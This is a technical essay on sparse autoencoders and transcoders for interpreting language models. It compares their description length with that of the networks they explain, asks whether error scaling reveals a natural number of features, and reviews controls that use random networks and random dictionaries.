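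OpenAI and Anthropic keep the dimensions of these models secret, so outsiders can't calculate the ratios, but the counting rules still give a sense of scale. GPT-4's dictionary has 32 billion weights for every thousand dimensions in the model's activation vectors. Even if Haiku had only 16 layers and a width of 2,048, like Llama-3.2-1B, its transcoder would have about 580 billion weights, and Haiku is presumably much larger.

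The number of latents can also overstate a dictionary's effective size. Gao and colleagues point out that only 12 million of the Sonnet dictionary's 34 million latents were alive. The rest had stopped activating during training, so deleting them would shrink the dictionary by almost two thirds and barely change its reconstructions. Better training methods reduced the share of dead latents to 7% in the GPT-4 dictionary.

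Even at this size, the reconstructions are not exact. With the dictionary in place, GPT-4 predicts text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The Haiku transcoder has a normalised error of 21.7%. The weight counts in the table do not include the error terms.

### From weights to bits

A weight can take many bits to store or almost none, so a ratio of weight counts is not a ratio of description lengths.

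The simplest way to shorten either description is *quantisation*, which stores each weight less precisely. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, by chanind-goodfire, reports that SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-3B did as well with 16-bit weights as with 32-bit ones. On Gemma, this held even for rare tokens with unusually large activations, where other savings during training raised the error more than twentyfold. But language models tolerate quantisation too, and engineers often run them at 4 bits per weight. The wide transcoder would have to use less than one bit per weight to match the size of a Gemma MLP layer stored at 16 bits per weight, and less than a quarter of a bit to match one stored at 4 bits.

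A dictionary's decoder weights matter only when their latent is active, so the weights of rarely active latents can be stored less precisely. In the wide Gemma transcoder with 100 active latents, the average latent is active on about 0.04% of tokens. Suppose we adapt Fel and colleagues' code so that each weight takes half the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens on which it is used. Over a billion tokens, a weight used on every token then takes about 15 bits, and a weight in the average latent's decoder takes about 9. If the encoder's weights get no such reduction, the transcoder's description shrinks only from 17 to about 14 times the length of the layer's.

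Cross-layer transcoders probably have more redundancy. Ameisen and colleagues found that some latents write mainly to one or a few layers, so many of their other decoder vectors should compress well. They also suggested, but had not tried, having all latents share one linear map between each pair of layers instead of using separate decoders. For the Llama transcoder, this would reduce 20.4 billion weights to about 4.8 billion, which is still about four times the size of the network.

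### How compressible the network is

The network's own description can also be much shorter than its parameter count suggests. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect its length to how many different settings of the weights produce nearly the same predictions. If $W$ is the space of all possible settings, and $V(\varepsilon)$ is the volume of those whose predictions are within $\varepsilon$ of the target (in KL divergence), then specifying an adequate network takes

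$$\log_2 \frac{\mathrm{Vol}(W)}{V(\varepsilon)}$$

bits. A behaviour that many settings produce is cheap to specify, because the sender doesn't have to say which of them to use.

Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, both between −1 and 1, and the correct output is always zero. Only the product matters, so if $a$ is close to zero, $b$ can be anything. If we require the error, $(ab)^2$, to be at most one millionth, about 0.8% of all settings are good enough, and specifying one takes 7 bits. Suppose a second network also has two parameters, but its error is $a^2 + b^2$, so both numbers have to be small. Fewer than one setting in a million is then good enough, and specifying one takes 20 bits.

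Classical MDL theory covers the second kind of model, in which every parameter matters separately. *Singular learning theory* extends the analysis to the first kind, which includes neural networks. Urdshals and colleagues prove that there is a two-part code for $n$ observations whose length exceeds the ideal by

$$\lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n$$

plus a bounded amount. Here $\lambda$ is the *learning coefficient*, which measures how fast the volume of good settings shrinks as the tolerance tightens, and $m$ is a smaller correction called the multiplicity. In a classical model with $k$ parameters, $\lambda$ equals $k/2$, which gives the same half-logarithm per parameter. In a neural network, $\lambda$ can be far smaller than $k/2$.

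To see whether this matters in practice, Urdshals and colleagues estimated a local version of $\lambda$ for Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, at many points during training, and measured how far they could compress each model before its loss rose by a set amount. Models with larger estimates of $\lambda$ were generally harder to compress. For quantisation, the relationship was linear over a large part of training.

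The agreement is encouraging but doesn't yet give a description length for Gemma or GPT-2. Nobody knows the true learning coefficient of a large transformer, so Urdshals and colleagues also treat the compression results as a check on the estimates. The theorem holds in the limit of unlimited data and assumes that the family of models contains the true distribution. It does show that counting 16 bits for every parameter can greatly overstate a network's description length, which would make the explanation look better than it should. A dictionary is singular in the same way, since dead latents, for instance, can have any weights. A fair comparison would therefore need an estimate of $\lambda$ for both the network and the dictionary.

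### Labels and connections

None of these counts includes the labels that make latents readable. A ten-word label takes roughly 500 bits as plain text, while the weights of one latent in the Gemma transcoder take about 82,000 bits at 16 bits per weight. But a label can't replace the weights, because it doesn't determine exactly when the latent is active or how strongly.

The labels for one wide Gemma transcoder would total 2.6 million words and take about 175 hours to read at 250 words per minute. Reading the labels for all 34 layers would take almost three years of full-time work. Draye and colleagues describe even producing such explanations for millions of latents as a major bottleneck.

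A reader who wants to know how the network computes something also needs the connections between latents. Ameisen and colleagues call the direct ones *virtual weights*. For a latent $s$ in one layer and a latent $t$ in a later layer, the virtual weight is

$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell} \mathbf{d}_{s,\ell},\ \mathbf{e}_t \Big\rangle,$$

where $\mathbf{d}_{s,\ell}$ is the vector that $s$ writes to layer $\ell$, $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the encoder vector of $t$, and the sum runs over the layers from that of $s$ up to the one before $t$. Influence that passes through attention comes on top of this and depends on the prompt.

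The number of virtual weights grows with the square of the number of latents. The Llama transcoder has about 515 billion virtual weights, 25 times the number of weights it stores. The Haiku transcoder has over 400 trillion if the model has at least ten layers. Neurons in different layers also have virtual weights between them, but Gemma 3 4B has 262,144 latents per layer and only 10,240 neurons, so it has 655 times as many virtual weights between latents as between neurons.

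Strictly speaking, virtual weights add nothing to the description length, because anyone with the encoders and decoders can calculate them. But many of them are meaningless. Millions of latents share the same few thousand dimensions, so nearly every pair has some overlap, and two latents that are never active together can still have a large virtual weight between them. Ameisen and colleagues call this *interference*. When they listed the strongest connections of a latent that promotes the names of games, many led to latents with no clear relation to games.

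Their remedy is to weight each connection by how often and how strongly the two latents are active together:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st},$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the latents' activations. This made many more of the connections interpretable, but the averages have to come from running the model on text, so they are extra information that the transcoder's weights don't contain. They also affect the ranking a lot. Some connections with tiny virtual weights become strong after the adjustment, and the method handles inhibition poorly.

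Restricting the analysis to one kind of problem works better. Ameisen and colleagues could interpret most of the connections without the adjustment when they looked only at latents active on two-digit addition problems. In their 18-layer model, 2,931 latents are prominent on these problems, which still leaves up to 4.3 million possible connections.

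## Does loss scaling reveal a natural number of features?

All of these sizes depend on the dictionary width, which researchers choose before training. If a network represents a definite number of features, there is a correct width, and the network determines the length of the explanation. Otherwise, researchers can make the explanation almost as long as they like. The obvious test is to train dictionaries of many widths and look for a point where extra latents stop reducing the loss.

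### Tests with a known answer

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) proposed defining features as the simplest factorisation of a network's activations. Dictionary learning approximates a table of activations by a product $SD$, where $D$ lists the directions and $S$ lists how strongly each direction is active on each input. The update modelled the entries of both tables with histograms and summed their negative log probabilities to get the *total information*. Adding directions makes $D$ larger but can make $S$ sparser, so the total can have a minimum. On artificial data, this method finds the number of features.

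Anthropic tested whether the minimum falls in the right place by generating sparse vectors from a known number of factors and projecting them at random into 32 dimensions. They then ran dictionary learning with many widths and sparsity penalties. On a plot of error against total information, the solutions dipped and "bounced" back when the width matched the true number of factors. Dictionaries of that width gave the best trade-off between error and information, and their directions were closest to the true ones. Anthropic thought that similar bounces in real data would be significant evidence for "real features".

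Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, count features more directly. They take each latent's share $p_i$ of the total activation over a dataset and define the effective number of features as

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i .$$

If four latents have equal shares of the activation, $F = 4$. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, $F$ is about 1.2.

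They tried this on a network with 64 hidden neurons that had learned three parity tasks, each of which was to determine whether the number of ones among four bits is odd. Their SAEs had between 32 and 1,024 latents. With a sparsity penalty of 0.1 or more, $F$ levelled off as the dictionary widened. With a penalty of 0.01, it kept growing across the whole range, and a penalty of 10 suppressed the features altogether. Bereska and colleagues compare the problem to measuring a coastline, whose measured length increases when a shorter ruler is used.

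The plateau shows that the number of features can converge, but only after someone has chosen the penalty. Parity tasks, unlike language models, have a known limit on how many meaningful features there can be. Endless growth in the count must therefore come from arbitrary splitting, which makes the choice of penalty easy to defend on those tasks.

Anthropic's researchers looked for similar signs in trained networks and didn't find them. Total information did not reliably indicate the quality of Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes an earlier attempt on small networks that classify handwritten digits, with 16 to 64 neurons per layer. The reconstruction error showed no "elbow" as the number of latents grew, though the team had hoped for one. To reach a low error, they needed either many active latents per image or about as many latents as images,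 which is close to a lookup table.

### Error curves for language models

Larger networks give smooth curves too. Gao and colleagues fitted the error of their GPT-4 dictionaries with the formula

$$L(n,k) = A(k)\,n^{-\alpha(k)} + B(k),$$

where $n$ is the dictionary width, $k$ is the number of active latents, and $L$ is the squared error as a fraction of the variance. Their fitted constants give

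$$A(k) = 0.61\,k^{0.26}, \qquad \alpha(k) = 0.017 + 0.042\ln k, \qquad B(k) = 0.27\,k^{-0.085}.$$

With 128 active latents, the exponent $\alpha$ is 0.22 and the floor $B$ is about 0.18. The formula predicts an error of 34% for 131,000 latents, 23% for 17 million, and 20% for a billion, if it holds that far. Halving the part of the error above the floor takes 23 times as many latents, or 71 times as many when only 32 are active.

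The floor $B(k)$ is an amount of error that the curve approaches gradually without reaching it at any particular width, so it doesn't mark the point where the dictionary has run out of features to find. The floor also depends on $k$. It is 20% with 32 active latents and 18% with 128, although the network and its features are the same in both cases.

Gao and colleagues didn't initially expect a floor, but added one because it made the formula fit much better. They suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure or, in the extreme case, unstructured noise. Noise would look like a floor because it takes so many latents to cover. By standard quantisation theory, if a code can only choose the nearest of $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, the squared error falls as $n^{-2/d}$, so halving it in 768 dimensions would take $2^{384}$ times as many points. The error still falls to zero in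 the limit, because an infinitely wide dictionary can be a perfect lookup table, which Gao and colleagues call "completely structure-less and uninteresting". The fitted floor therefore describes a trend only over the widths people have trained.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) give a simpler check in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 with the same sparsity penalty, doubling the width each time.

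| Width | L0 | Mean squared error | Reduction from previous width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 18% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 15% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 14% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 10% |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 9% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 9% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 6% |

The gains shrink as width increases, but they do not stop at any width. Some of the slowdown may also come from training. All eight SAEs were trained on 300 million tokens, but Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens a GPT-2 dictionary needs to converge grows roughly as $n^{0.6}$. By that rule, the widest SAE here needs about 18 times as many tokens as the narrowest.

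### Why a power law has no special width

A smooth curve is what we should expect if there are many features and most of them are rare. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show this with a model borrowed from research on how neural networks improve with size. The model treats SAE training as a problem of dividing $N$ latents among features. Feature $i$ is present on a fraction $p_i$ of inputs, and its loss is $L_i(n_i)$ if it gets $n_i$ latents. The best SAE minimises

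$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

In the simplest case every feature is either on or off, so one latent captures it completely and a second is useless. The best strategy is to give one latent to each of the $N$ most common features. If each occurrence of a missing feature adds one unit of error, the error that remains is the total frequency of all the features after the $N$th. Suppose that frequencies fall as $p_i = C\,i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. Then the remaining error is

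$$\sum_{i>N} C\,i^{-(1+\alpha)} \approx \int_N^\infty C\,i^{-(1+\alpha)}\,di = \frac{C}{\alpha}\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

Including the sparsity penalty only rescales this and adds a constant. At $\alpha = 0.5$, quadrupling the width halves the error, whether the width grows from 1,000 latents to 4,000 or from a million to four million, and at every width there is another, slightly rarer feature still to add.

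If the list did end, at feature $M$, the error would be $(C/\alpha)(N^{-\alpha} - M^{-\alpha})$, which falls faster than a power law as $N$ approaches $M$. At $\alpha = 0.5$, a dictionary a quarter as wide as the full list would have half the error that the power law predicts. The curves for GPT-4 and GPT-2 flatten instead. The list could still be finite, because noise or other error could hide the downward bend if $M$ is large, but the widths tested so far show no sign of an end.

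The assumption about frequencies is roughly right, at least for latents. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how often the latents of three Gemma 2 2B dictionaries are active. Over the middle of the range, the frequencies follow a power law with exponents from −1.00 to −1.20, so $\alpha$ is between 0 and 0.2. This is close to the values that Gao and colleagues' formula gives for GPT-4. The rarest latents are rarer than the power law predicts, which could mean that the features are running out. However, the measurement used only 100,000 tokens, too few to reliably estimate the frequencies of latents that are active once in 100,000 tokens or less. The frequencies of latents may also differ from those of the network's own features, because a dictionary may split or merge features.

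### Curved families of features

The simple model fails if a feature can use more than one latent. The activations of a feature that varies continuously, such as the orientation of a curve, form a curved surface, or *manifold*. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points around a circle. Each latent covered an arc, and adding latents kept reducing the loss slightly until there were dozens of them, though the later ones only made the arcs narrower.

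Suppose that $n$ latents reduce the loss on each family to $n^{-\beta}$. At the best allocation, one more latent must be equally useful in every family, so $p_i\,n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$ has to be the same for all of them. This gives

$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}.$$

If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, new latents keep spreading to rarer features, and the number of features found grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the most common families keep a fixed share of the latents however wide the dictionary becomes, and the number of features found grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, increasing the number of latents tenfold increases the number of features found by a factor of 5.4.

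In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, Michaud and colleagues found that an SAE with 100 million latents would discover just 3 million features, because the other 97 million latents would all go to that one curved family. We could then infer almost nothing about the number of features from the number of latents.

It isn't clear that real SAEs behave this way. When points on the manifold also varied in distance from the origin, the SAEs in these experiments did not tile it, and the loss soon stopped improving. If real manifolds vary in the same way, the problem may be minor. The frequencies Peter and Søgaard measured also suggest a small $\alpha$, and a family can absorb latents without limit only if its $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$. Michaud and colleagues leave the question open, because nobody knows the true frequencies or shapes of a language model's features.

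Curvature might also explain the floor. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to 844 public SAEs covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Gao and colleagues' formula comes from a single layer of GPT-4. Only two SAE widths were available at every layer of a model, which is too few to estimate a floor, so the first fits left it out. Zaher and colleagues then compared each layer's exponent with the geometry of its activations. In the 9B model, curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation in the exponent between layers, and the number of dimensions in which activations vary locally accounted for 81%. Geometry also predicted the exponents of held-out blocks of layers better than depth in the network did.

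Curvature and dimension tend to rise together in Gemma, so Zaher and colleagues separated their effects using 150 artificial manifolds. They trained SAEs with 256 to 4,096 latents on each. Among manifolds with at least seven dimensions, the number of dimensions explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell with width, and curvature explained 9%. Curvature explained 51% of the variation in the error left at the largest width, and dimension explained 23%. Exactly flat manifolds left almost no error, which makes sense because adding up a few fixed directions gives a flat surface, and a curved manifold bends away from any flat surface that touches it.

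The evidence for actual floors in Gemma is much weaker. Only three layers in each model had SAEs of enough widths to fit a curve with a floor. In both models the floors ranked in the same order as curvature and dimension, but this would happen by chance about one time in 36. SAEs of different widths also had different training budgets. If the explanation is right, though, the floor mostly reflects the shape of the activations, and two networks with the same number of features could have very different floors.

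### The width that a two-part code selects

A two-part code does select a particular width, even when the error curve has no elbow. The following calculation, which is not in any of these papers, combines the capacity-allocation model with such a code. Suppose that a dictionary of $N$ latents leaves $A N^{-\alpha}$ bits of corrections per token that a wider one could remove. The capacity-allocation model gives this form if every occurrence of a missing feature takes the same number of bits to correct. If each latent takes $c$ bits to store, the part of the message that depends on the width is, for $T$ tokens,

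$$T A N^{-\alpha} + cN.$$

Widening the dictionary by one latent saves $\alpha T A N^{-\alpha-1}$ bits and adds $c$. The message is shortest when the two are equal, at

$$N^* = \left(\frac{\alpha A T}{c}\right)^{1/(1+\alpha)}.$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$, the best width grows as $T^{2/3}$, so multiplying the number of tokens by 1,000 multiplies the number of latents by 100. At $\alpha = 0.2$, which is closer to the measured values, the same increase in tokens multiplies the number of latents by 316. The widths in the table are for $A$ = 1,000 bits and latents that each store 768 numbers at 8 bits per number. This value of $A$ is arbitrary, but changing it multiplies all the widths in a column by the same factor.

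| Tokens to encode | Best width, $\alpha = 0.5$ | Best width, $\alpha = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,900 | 5,800 |
| 1 billion | 190,000 | 1.8 million |
| 1 trillion | 19 million | 580 million |

This is the earlier break-even calculation for a whole dictionary, applied to one latent at a time. If each use saves 20 bits, a latent that takes 6,144 bits to store must be active about 307 times to break even. The best width is then the number of features that occur at least 307 times in the text. We could similarly count the words of English by including every word that appears at least 307 times in a collection of books, but the count would grow as we added books.

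A more careful code changes the figures slightly. Naming a latent takes more bits in a wider dictionary, which makes the best width somewhat smaller. If we also store each parameter more precisely as the data grow, as Fel and colleagues do, then going from a billion tokens to a trillion at $\alpha = 0.5$ buys about 83 times more latents instead of 100. Neither change makes the best width independent of $T$. Only a finite list of features would do that, since the best width would rise to $M$ and then stay there. (A decomposition of the weights might behave differently, because the weights don't grow with the amount of text.)

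A dictionary can also finish training long before it saves as many bits as it takes to store. Gao and colleagues estimate that a dictionary 100 times wider needs 16 to 20 times as much text to converge. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the two-part code needs 1,000 times as much text to justify the same increase. Good convergence is therefore not evidence that a width is right.

The tolerance for mistakes matters as well as the amount of data. In *Communication Complexity of Universal Features*, Hu, Jayant and colleagues (2026) ask how many bits a sender needs so that a receiver can later answer any yes-or-no question from a given family, with an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ on each question. For an SAE, the questions are whether particular latents are active. If at most $k$ latents are active at once, their theorem gives a length of order $k\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits. This length doesn't depend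 on the size of the dictionary, because at most $k/\varepsilon$ latents can be active on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, and the receiver can answer "no" for the others. With 100 latents active at once, the receiver needs information about at most 10,000 latents for a 1% error rate, or 100,000 for 0.1%.

### Whether latents agree across widths and seeds

A correct set of features could exist even if no curve reveals its size. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that dictionary learning with an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of features, and that narrower dictionaries return a coarser summary of them. If so, the exact width would matter less, since every dictionary would describe the same features at a different level of detail.

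Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find *canonical* units, meaning a unique and complete set of features that can't be broken down further. They first added latents from a wide SAE to a narrower one. Of the 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the SAE with 768, including one that responds to the phrase "make sure". Adding such latents usually reduced the narrower SAE's error, so it had missed some information completely. Most of the other latents duplicated something the narrower SAE already had, and adding them increased the error unless they replaced their counterparts.

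They then tested whether the latents of a wide SAE were at least indivisible by training a second SAE, a *meta-SAE*, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE rewrites each direction as a sum of about four entries from a list of 2,304. The latent for Albert Einstein splits into entries for science, famous people, space, German, electricity and words starting with E. Given the labels of a latent's entries, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

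This is decent evidence that many latents in wide dictionaries are combinations of simpler ones, which a sparsity penalty encourages. But the meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the latent for Einstein may contain something that its parts don't capture. Someone also chose the width of the dictionary the parts come from. The compression is quite good, since the list and the combinations take about 5% as many numbers as the original directions, although nearly half of the variance is lost.

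Uniqueness is easier to test because it only requires training the same SAE twice from different random starting points, or *seeds*. Early results looked encouraging. Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries of 4,096 latents from two separately trained one-layer transformers. The median correlation between a latent's activity and that of its closest counterpart was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

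Larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their latents between seeds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the latents were shared between seeds. SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents active agreed less than older SAEs that penalize activity, even at the same sparsity. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), which follows their method, counts a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of the same latent in the other SAE. This allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees, so the criterion is not especially strict.

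The disagreement matters less than one might expect from the 30% figure. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) estimates how likely each latent is to reappear in a new run. The stable latents carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface details of the text, but they aren't just noise. In artificial data, runs with different seeds recovered the same small subspace but different directions within it. If this also happens in real dictionaries, it might be possible to count subspaces even where the number of latents is arbitrary.

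Better training also helps. An ordinary SAE has to choose its active latents in a single step. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that instead solves a small optimisation problem for every input and penalises latents that are active together and point in similar directions. On artificial data, it recovered the true dictionary almost perfectly in all 16 settings, including several where ordinary SAEs failed. On two vision models and two small language models, the average cosine similarity between matched latents from different seeds was 0.84, which is 18% higher than the average of six other methods but only 2% higher than the best of them. For agreement about when latents are active, the gain over the best alternative was 13%. The method takes more computation than ordinary SAE training, and nobody has shown that the improvement carries over to models with billions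 of parameters.

Training runs can agree closely at each dictionary width and still give a different number of features every time the dictionary gets wider, so more consistent latents don't determine the right width. Choi and colleagues trained dictionaries with 3,072 to 12,288 latents, and the wider ones had more latents that reappeared across seeds. In the vision model CLIP, a narrow dictionary had one latent for golden retrievers, while a wider one with more active latents had six related ones, for things like fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies.

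## Comparisons with random networks and random dictionaries

Latents can agree across training runs without showing anything about what the network has learned, because a dictionary trained on a language model's activations also captures the structure of the text that produced them. Researchers try to separate what the network has learned from the structure of the text with a *control*, which repeats the analysis after removing the thing it is supposed to detect. Interpretability researchers sometimes call these controls dead-salmon tests, after a brain-scanning study in which a common analysis found apparent brain activity in a dead salmon.

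One kind of control randomises the network's weights and trains an ordinary dictionary on its activations. If a score is nearly the same as for the trained network, it doesn't measure what the network learned. Another control keeps the trained network and randomises part of the dictionary, which tests whether the score measures what the dictionary learned. An unchanged score doesn't prove that there was nothing to find, because the score may be unable to detect it.

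### Dictionaries for untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the first control on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their main SAEs had 64 latents for every dimension of the activation vector, with 32 active per token. They compared five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model;
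- the model at "step 0", before any training;
- a model with random weights, drawn so that each matrix kept the mean and variance of its trained counterpart;
- the same, but with the trained vectors for input and output tokens left in place;
- the trained model with a new random vector for every occurrence of a token, so that a word never looks the same twice.

The last version has nothing consistent for a latent to respond to, so a sensible score should be at chance.

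A language model labelled 100 latents from each SAE. It then used each label to judge whether the marked tokens in a text activate the latent. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the version with random token vectors scored near chance. Variance explained was also broadly similar for the trained and randomised versions. In small models such as Pythia-70M, the randomised versions had noticeably lower labelling scores than the trained ones.

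One simple measure did separate trained models from randomised ones. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased with depth, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In randomised models, it stayed low because most latents responded to only one or a few tokens.

Bricken and colleagues had seen the same thing in 2023 in a one-layer model with random weights. Its dictionary had many latents for single tokens, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. In a forum thread that asked *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* results, commenters cited this control and argued that single-token latents explain the high scores. A label such as "active on the word *file*" is easy to write and test. The commenters' argument doesn't really contradict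 Heap and colleagues, who say their result is about the scores and doesn't show that SAEs miss learned features.

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with a wider set of tests. They trained SAEs with about 16,000 latents on layer 10 of Pythia-1B, before and after the model was trained.

| Test | What it asks | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Can a few latents predict a known concept? | Trained, clearly |
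| Spurious correlation removal | Can deleting latents stop a classifier from using gender to guess a profession? | Trained, clearly |
| KL divergence score | How much of the network's behaviour survives reconstruction? | Trained, clearly |
| Automated labelling | Do the labels predict when latents are active? | Trained, slightly |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Does deleting one concept's latents leave other concepts alone? | Random |

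On sparse probing, the latents from the random network did about as well as direct probes of its activations, or worse. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into the unfavorable result in the last row, because that test measures changes in the accuracy of linear classifiers, which start from a much lower accuracy on the random network. The KL comparison has a similar problem, since a random network's predictions are nearly arbitrary whatever its activations are. The sparse probing row is therefore probably the most informative.

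Agreement between training runs also separates trained networks from random ones. In the main experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, about half of the latents for a trained GPT-2 reappeared in at least 95% of other runs. For a randomly initialised GPT-2, almost no latents were this stable, although many still had high labelling scores.

### Why untrained networks score so well

The first explanation is that text is already sparse. Most words are rare, and each has a fairly specific meaning, so a dictionary of words is also a dictionary of concepts. If this is right, scores should fall to chance when tokens lose their consistent vectors, and they did. Trained and random networks should also be easier to tell apart on data that isn't sparse in this way. In chess, a useful concept such as a knight fork need not be rare, and earlier work on board-game models found that SAEs extracted far more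 structure from trained chess networks than from random ones.

This still leaves the question of how the structure survives many layers of random weights. The second explanation is that **random layers preserve it**. Suppose an activation is a sum of a few directions, $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z} + \text{noise}$, where most entries of $\mathbf{z}$ are zero. A layer that multiplies by a random matrix $W$ gives

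$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\mathbf{z} + W\,\text{noise}.$$

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of $\mathbf{z}$ are active, so a new SAE can find a similarly sparse code. In a test by Karvonen and colleagues, linear classifiers using the random network's full activations were 84% accurate, compared with 94% for those using the trained network's. Much of the information about a text's topic or language therefore passes through the random layers.

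Heap and colleagues also suggest that random layers might create sparsity. In their toy experiments, a small random network with a nonlinearity made word vectors easier to reconstruct sparsely. If so, even random token vectors should become easier to reconstruct in deeper layers, but in the version of Pythia with random token vectors, the errors tended to rise with depth. The test isn't decisive, because that version kept its trained weights.

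Gerasimov and colleagues' result does not fit easily with a simple version of the preservation account. If a random network only passed along a fixed list of token directions, different runs should find many of the same ones. But each run may have grouped the tokens differently, because the dictionary had only 16,384 latents for GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. A dictionary with more latents than tokens would test this.

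The third explanation is that **the scores are weak**. An average over latents gives trivial ones full credit, and a vague label can easily pass a test that compares activating texts with random texts. If so, harder tests should separate trained networks from random ones, and several do. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for 175 concepts in the raw dimensions of language models, without a dictionary. Its procedure found none in untrained versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, and 11 in an untrained Mistral 7B. The average detection score for the random models was still 0.60 to 0.68, where chance is 0.5, and the paper attributes this to similarities between token vectors that survive random projection. The second and third explanations are therefore compatible, since random networks keep some structure and a weak score can't distinguish them from networks with more.

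Labelling scores also depend heavily on how researchers compute them. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) varied the text corpus, the sample of examples, the labelling model and the wording of the labels, and found that such choices account for most of the variation in scores. A small difference in score between a trained and a random network is hard to interpret if switching the labelling model could change scores by the same amount.

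### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the network and randomised the dictionary. They trained SAEs on two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B, using 500 million tokens, and compared them with three baselines:

- The **frozen decoder** has random directions that never change. Training adjusts only the encoder.
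- The **frozen encoder** reverses this. Each latent responds to a random projection of the activation, and training adjusts only its threshold and its direction in the decoder.
- The **soft-frozen decoder** starts with random directions and lets them move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

The third baseline came from an observation during training. One SAE explained 80% of the variance after 5% of its training steps, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions had hardly moved. Korznikov and colleagues suspected that SAEs get most of their performance from small adjustments to a large random dictionary.

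The table gives their results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using dictionaries with 73,728 latents, 160 of them active per token. The last row shows the score a dictionary with no information would get. Its value for causal editing is an estimate.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
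| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
| No information | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | About 0.5 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, because the baselines score 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. These figures use the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline does well on all of them. The soft-frozen decoder is the best baseline on reconstruction and causal editing, but it scores 0.126 below the trained SAE on probing with five latents. Across all layers and SAE types, the trained SAE was significantly better than the baseline in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

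The causal-editing scores are also less similar than they look. The test replaces some of a word's latents with those of another word, for instance so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says that Parisians speak French. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving other facts alone. An edit that does nothing fails at the first and succeeds at the second, which gives about 0.5. One frozen decoder for Llama explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485. In the table, the trained SAE scores 0.22 above 0.5, and the frozen decoder only 0.05 above it. On the other two layers, every dictionary scored between 0.48 and 0.54, so the test can hardly distinguish any of them from no edit.

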